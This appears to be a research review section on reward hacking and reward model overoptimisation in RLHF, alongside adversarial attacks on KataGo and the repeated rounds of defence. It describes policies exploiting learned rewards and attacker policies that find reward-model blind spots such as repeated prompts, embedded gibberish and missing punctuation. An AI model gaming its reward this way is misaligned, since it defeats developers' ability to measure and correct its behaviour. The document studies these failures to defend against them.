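Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated relabelling with simulated labels. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it.

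In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point if the policy restarted from its original version in every round. The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains were small after the third round for most versions of the method, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in all of them.

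Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best, unsurprisingly, since by the fourth round this meant four times as much data. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one. They had no more data than it did, so the improvement came from which outputs the labels covered. The shift view predicts this, but so does the adversarial view, because the latest comparisons include outputs that exploited the previous reward model.

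Another measurement fits the shift view more closely. An average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores. The mismatch was small while the policy's answers resembled the labelled ones, and it grew again in every round as the policy moved further from them. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the remaining gap would eventually close.

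Repairing the reward model did not always repair the policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimised early and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models had new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which limits what further training can change. Moving the policy part of the way back towards its starting point produced steady improvement but couldn't rescue the worst runs.

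Giving an exploit a low rating helps correct the next reward model, but the developers may also have to discard the policy and start again. This complicates the argument that a fragile reward model is tolerable because people will rate each exploit poorly as it appears.

### Correcting a hand-written reward

Relabelling can also repair a hand-written reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of self-driving cars rewarded for their average speed. The cars may learn to block the on-ramps to a motorway, which keeps the traffic on it moving quickly.

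Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the original reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward and collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a trusted reference policy. A comparison doesn't show which of the two scores was wrong. If people prefer the reference policy's driving, the correction could raise the reward for that driving or lower the reward for blocking the ramps. They penalise raising the reward, because they expect most errors in hand-written rewards to be scores that are too high. They also penalise any correction where the original reward already ranked the pair correctly. Both penalties fade over time, in case the assumption is wrong.

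On simulated tasks known for reward hacking, this method matched or beat every alternative tested, and it needed far fewer preference comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Few comparisons are wasted because they focus on behaviour where the policy has found something to exploit.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that for a variant of the method, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true value of any behaviour is a weighted sum of known features. Each comparison therefore helps estimate the same few weights, so correcting one score improves the scores everywhere. Nobody has a similar guarantee for a neural network, where correcting the score of one output can leave a closely related one overrated.

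### Searching for failures before the policy does

Developers can also attack the reward model themselves and train it on what they find. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this by training a second policy as the attacker. It looks for answers that the target reward model $r_1$ scores highly and another reward model $r_2$ scores very low:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_1(x, y) - \lambda\, r_2(x, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to } r_1(x, y) > T(x)$$

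The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, which pushes the search towards bad answers rather than good answers that one model scores slightly higher than the other does. With equal weights, the success rate in a simulated test fell from 93% to 16%.

They tried the attack on three leading reward models and showed people 50 pairs of answers for each. In every pair, the reward model had ranked the attacker's answer above an ordinary one. People disagreed with that ranking in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger one overrated answers without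 punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by adding about 1,000 of these failures to its training data and retraining it from scratch. They label the failures without human raters. They keep only answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, pair each with an ordinary answer that scores above average, and mark the ordinary answer as better. Judging by the human ratings, this rule would sometimes be wrong, and it could teach a reward model to mark down a few unusual answers that are no worse than the ordinary ones.

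With real preference data, a policy trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. In the simulated setting, where a gold model measured quality, the best quality reached during training rose only a little, so the repair mainly delayed the decline. Adding far more than 1,000 failures made the final policy worse, perhaps because the failures were too similar.

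After two rounds, the attack stopped working. This is the most encouraging result for the shift view, since errors seem to have run out quickly. But it applies to only one method of attack, which can't find an answer that both reward models overrate.

In experiments on other kinds of agent, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 versions of the same attack, each with different settings. The settings that damaged one defence most were mostly different from those that damaged another most. A reward model that withstands the attack that beat its predecessor may therefore still fail against a version tuned against the new model.

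### Letting several reward models disagree

Instead of finding errors in advance, developers can train several reward models and distrust any output on which they disagree. The simplest versions subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their average, or use the lowest score. Here are three models and three invented answers:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Average minus standard deviation | Lowest |
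|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 3.0, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Either pessimistic rule stops the exploit that only one model overrates, but averaging does not. Neither pessimistic rule stops the exploit that all three models overrate. Pessimism also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. An excellent answer that only one model scores highly would get the same low combined score as an exploit with the same individual scores.

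To see what disagreement can't detect, split each model's error on an answer into a part $s$ that all the models share and a part $e_k$ of its own. The average of $K$ models then has an error of

$$s + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves $s$ unchanged. If both parts have a variance of ½, a single model's error has a standard deviation of 1. Three models bring that down to 0.82, ten to 0.74, and no number of models brings it below 0.71. An optimiser working against a large ensemble therefore selects almost entirely for shared errors. The spread of the scores doesn't detect these errors, because it depends only on the $e_k$.

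Two studies from 2023 established the use of reward model ensembles against reward hacking. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested them with a gold reward model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run shared errors. Ensembles slowed reward hacking in this early work but didn't prevent it. Models trained on the same text and labels can share many mistakes.

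Later results help to explain why the gains were limited. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement on an answer and that answer's gold score. It was −0.70 for answers from their attacker but only −0.05 for ordinary answers, where a penalty for disagreement would have been mostly noise. Disagreement can therefore expose extreme failures, but it is a poor measure of quality before the policy reaches them.

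Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling all the labels.

### Does caution beforehand help?

A developer can also be cautious earlier, by keeping the policy close to a reference model during its first training on a fixed dataset. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this makes later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy by DPO at three strengths of this constraint. They then trained each version further against the average score of three reward models and checked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of damage adds up how far the learned score, relative to its starting value, exceeds accuracy.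 This total was 31 with the weakest constraint, 43 with the middle one and 146 with the strongest.

The evidence for this is weak. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The setting that controlled the first constraint also controlled the penalty in the later training, so the two effects can't be separated. The damage measure is also fragile, because it divides each quantity by its starting value. In the run with the weakest constraint, the gap between the two relative scores reached about minus 3 million. A first batch with no correct answers would produce numbers of that size, because the formula would then divide by about one ten-millionth.

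Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also conflicts with their own measurements. They argue that a strong constraint reduces the variety of the policy's answers, leaving it fewer ways to improve without exploiting the learned objective. But the measured variety was almost identical in all three versions, and the derivation in their appendix implies that a stronger constraint increases variety.

Wolf and colleagues' unrecoverable runs suggest that a policy with little variety could be easier to mislead. Sahoo and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that caution causes this. It also didn't include a penalty for disagreement between reward models, so it isn't evidence against pessimistic ensembles.

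### The attack on KataGo

Go has the longest record of attack and repair. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, plays far better than any human professional. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search through possible continuations improves on both. The estimate of who will win is a learned objective because KataGo learned it from games against itself and uses it to choose moves.

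Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These attackers could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. An early attacker, trained for only 20 GPU-days, tricked KataGo into passing too soon when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule and trained a new attacker.

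The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman search setting. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. For most of the game, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it had not become good at Go in general.

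Extra search only partly protected KataGo. When it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of games.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

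In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked newer versions of KataGo and ran nine rounds of attack and defence themselves. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to test whether KataGo's architecture caused its vulnerability.

| Defence | New attack's win rate | Further training for the attack (GPU-days) |
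|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% | 2,223, from scratch |
| Five months of ring positions (May 2023) | 47% | 1,155 |
| A year of ring positions (December 2023) | 65% | 1,098 |
| Positions from the latest attacks added (May 2024) | 75% | 293 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 1,005 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 409 |

The defending programs examined 4,096 positions per move, except the vision transformer, which examined 65,536. The compute figures below the top row are for training an existing attacker further, so those attackers also benefited from earlier training.

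Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. The December 2023 version of KataGo also lost 91% of games, at a lower search setting, to a quite different attack in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. After the developers added positions from this attack to the training games, the attack's win rate fell to zero, and that of the latest ring attack fell from 65% to 3%. Another 293 GPU-days of training then produced an attacker that built a bigger ring and won 75% of games.

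The nine rounds gave the defender some protection. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that had not taken part in them, and it won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The 59% in the table is for the attacker that had developed alongside the defender through all nine rounds.

The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so later ones may be harder to beat.

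### Why the repairs didn't spread

A person would see nearly all of these attacks as exploiting the same mistake. Anyone who understands one ring attack can avoid the others, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. KataGo apparently had to learn to defend against each version separately.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go experiments, KataGo's developer explained that rings almost never form when the program plays itself, so its training games contain too few to learn from. Rings also vary in many ways, such as whether they are large or small, whether they are solid or loosely connected, and whether the stones inside are safe or doomed. Ten independent yes-or-no properties like these would give 1,024 kinds of ring. The developer thinks each attacker stumbles on one or two kinds that work and has no reason to look for the rest.

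The trick with the two stones has a similar explanation. It depends on a rule against repeating earlier positions, which the developer estimates is irrelevant in at least 99.9% of positions. KataGo receives information about the rule, but in positions where the trick is used, its predictions stay the same when the rule changes.

This explanation fits both views. The errors exist because the training data hardly cover such positions, which is a problem of distribution shift. But a year of extra data on rings didn't remove the weakness, because attackers kept moving to rings that the data didn't cover, which fits the adversarial view.

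A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether a repair fixes more than one error. Suppose a scorer has 1,000 exploitable errors, all equally easy to find. Nine repairs leave 991 errors if each fixes only the error that prompted it, but about one if each also fixes half of the remaining errors. The Go results look closer to the first case, and the reward-model attack that failed after two rounds looks closer to the second, at least for errors that attack can find.

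### The costs of finding and fixing

Two of these studies give enough detail to compare the cost of finding errors with the cost of retraining the model to fix them:

| | Finding errors | Retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, nine rounds | 5,114 GPU-days | 282 GPU-days | 18 to 1 |
| Reward model, one round | 192 GPU-hours | 32 GPU-hours | 6 to 1 |

The Go figures are from Tseng and colleagues. The reward-model figures follow from the running times Bukharin and colleagues give for models with 8 billion parameters. In both cases, finding a new error takes much more compute than fixing a known one. Two rounds of repair tripled the total compute used to train a chatbot from 224 to 672 GPU-hours, mostly because of the search for new errors.

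Collecting fresh labels requires no separate search for errors, because training the policy already serves as that search. Developers must then pay for the labels and train a new reward model. Huang and colleagues, who proposed a reward model that reads the policy's internal activations, call full retraining at every iteration prohibitively expensive. Occasional retraining takes much less compute. In Bukharin and colleagues' setup, retraining once takes 32 GPU-hours, a seventh of the compute for an ordinary training run.

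Searching for errors is demanding for attackers too, but an attacker needs only one error that works, while a defender who wants worst-case reliability has to find them all. Tseng and colleagues suggest that more efficient ways to generate varied attacks could make full robustness possible in Go. The search became harder during their nine rounds. Several of the later attackers won few games once the defender examined 16 or more positions per move, although the last attacker beat every earlier defender.

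### What carries over from Go

KataGo is a good test case for reward models because it learned to judge Go positions from a limited set of examples, was extremely accurate on typical positions, and failed on rare ones that an optimiser could reach. It is not obvious that repairs to reward models would generalise better than repairs to KataGo. However, language models learn from far more varied data, which might help them treat many versions of an exploit as one mistake.

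In other ways, Go is easier to defend than a reward model. The rules decide who won, so every training game is correctly labelled automatically, whereas repairing a reward model depends on someone recognising the exploit as bad. All the repairs above had Go's advantage in some form, either because the labels came from a gold model, simulated preferences or the rules of Go, or because the answer was obviously broken. None of them tests what happens when an exploit would also fool the people labelling it.

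The attack on KataGo was also a more intensive search for exploits than ordinary training is. The attackers used hundreds or thousands of GPU-days against a fixed opponent, could query its network during their search, and faced no penalty for playing strangely. A policy in training usually receives only its scores, often has a KL penalty, and can raise its score by giving better answers.

The largest difference is how long the learned objective has to resist exploitation. KataGo has to withstand any opponent who downloads it, for as long as people use it, while a reward model used only to train a policy has to hold up until the next batch of labels. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model can often do this, at least when the labels are right and each round restarts from the original policy. But a learned objective that developers keep using after training, to pick the best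 of many answers or to choose an agent's plans, is in much the same position as KataGo.
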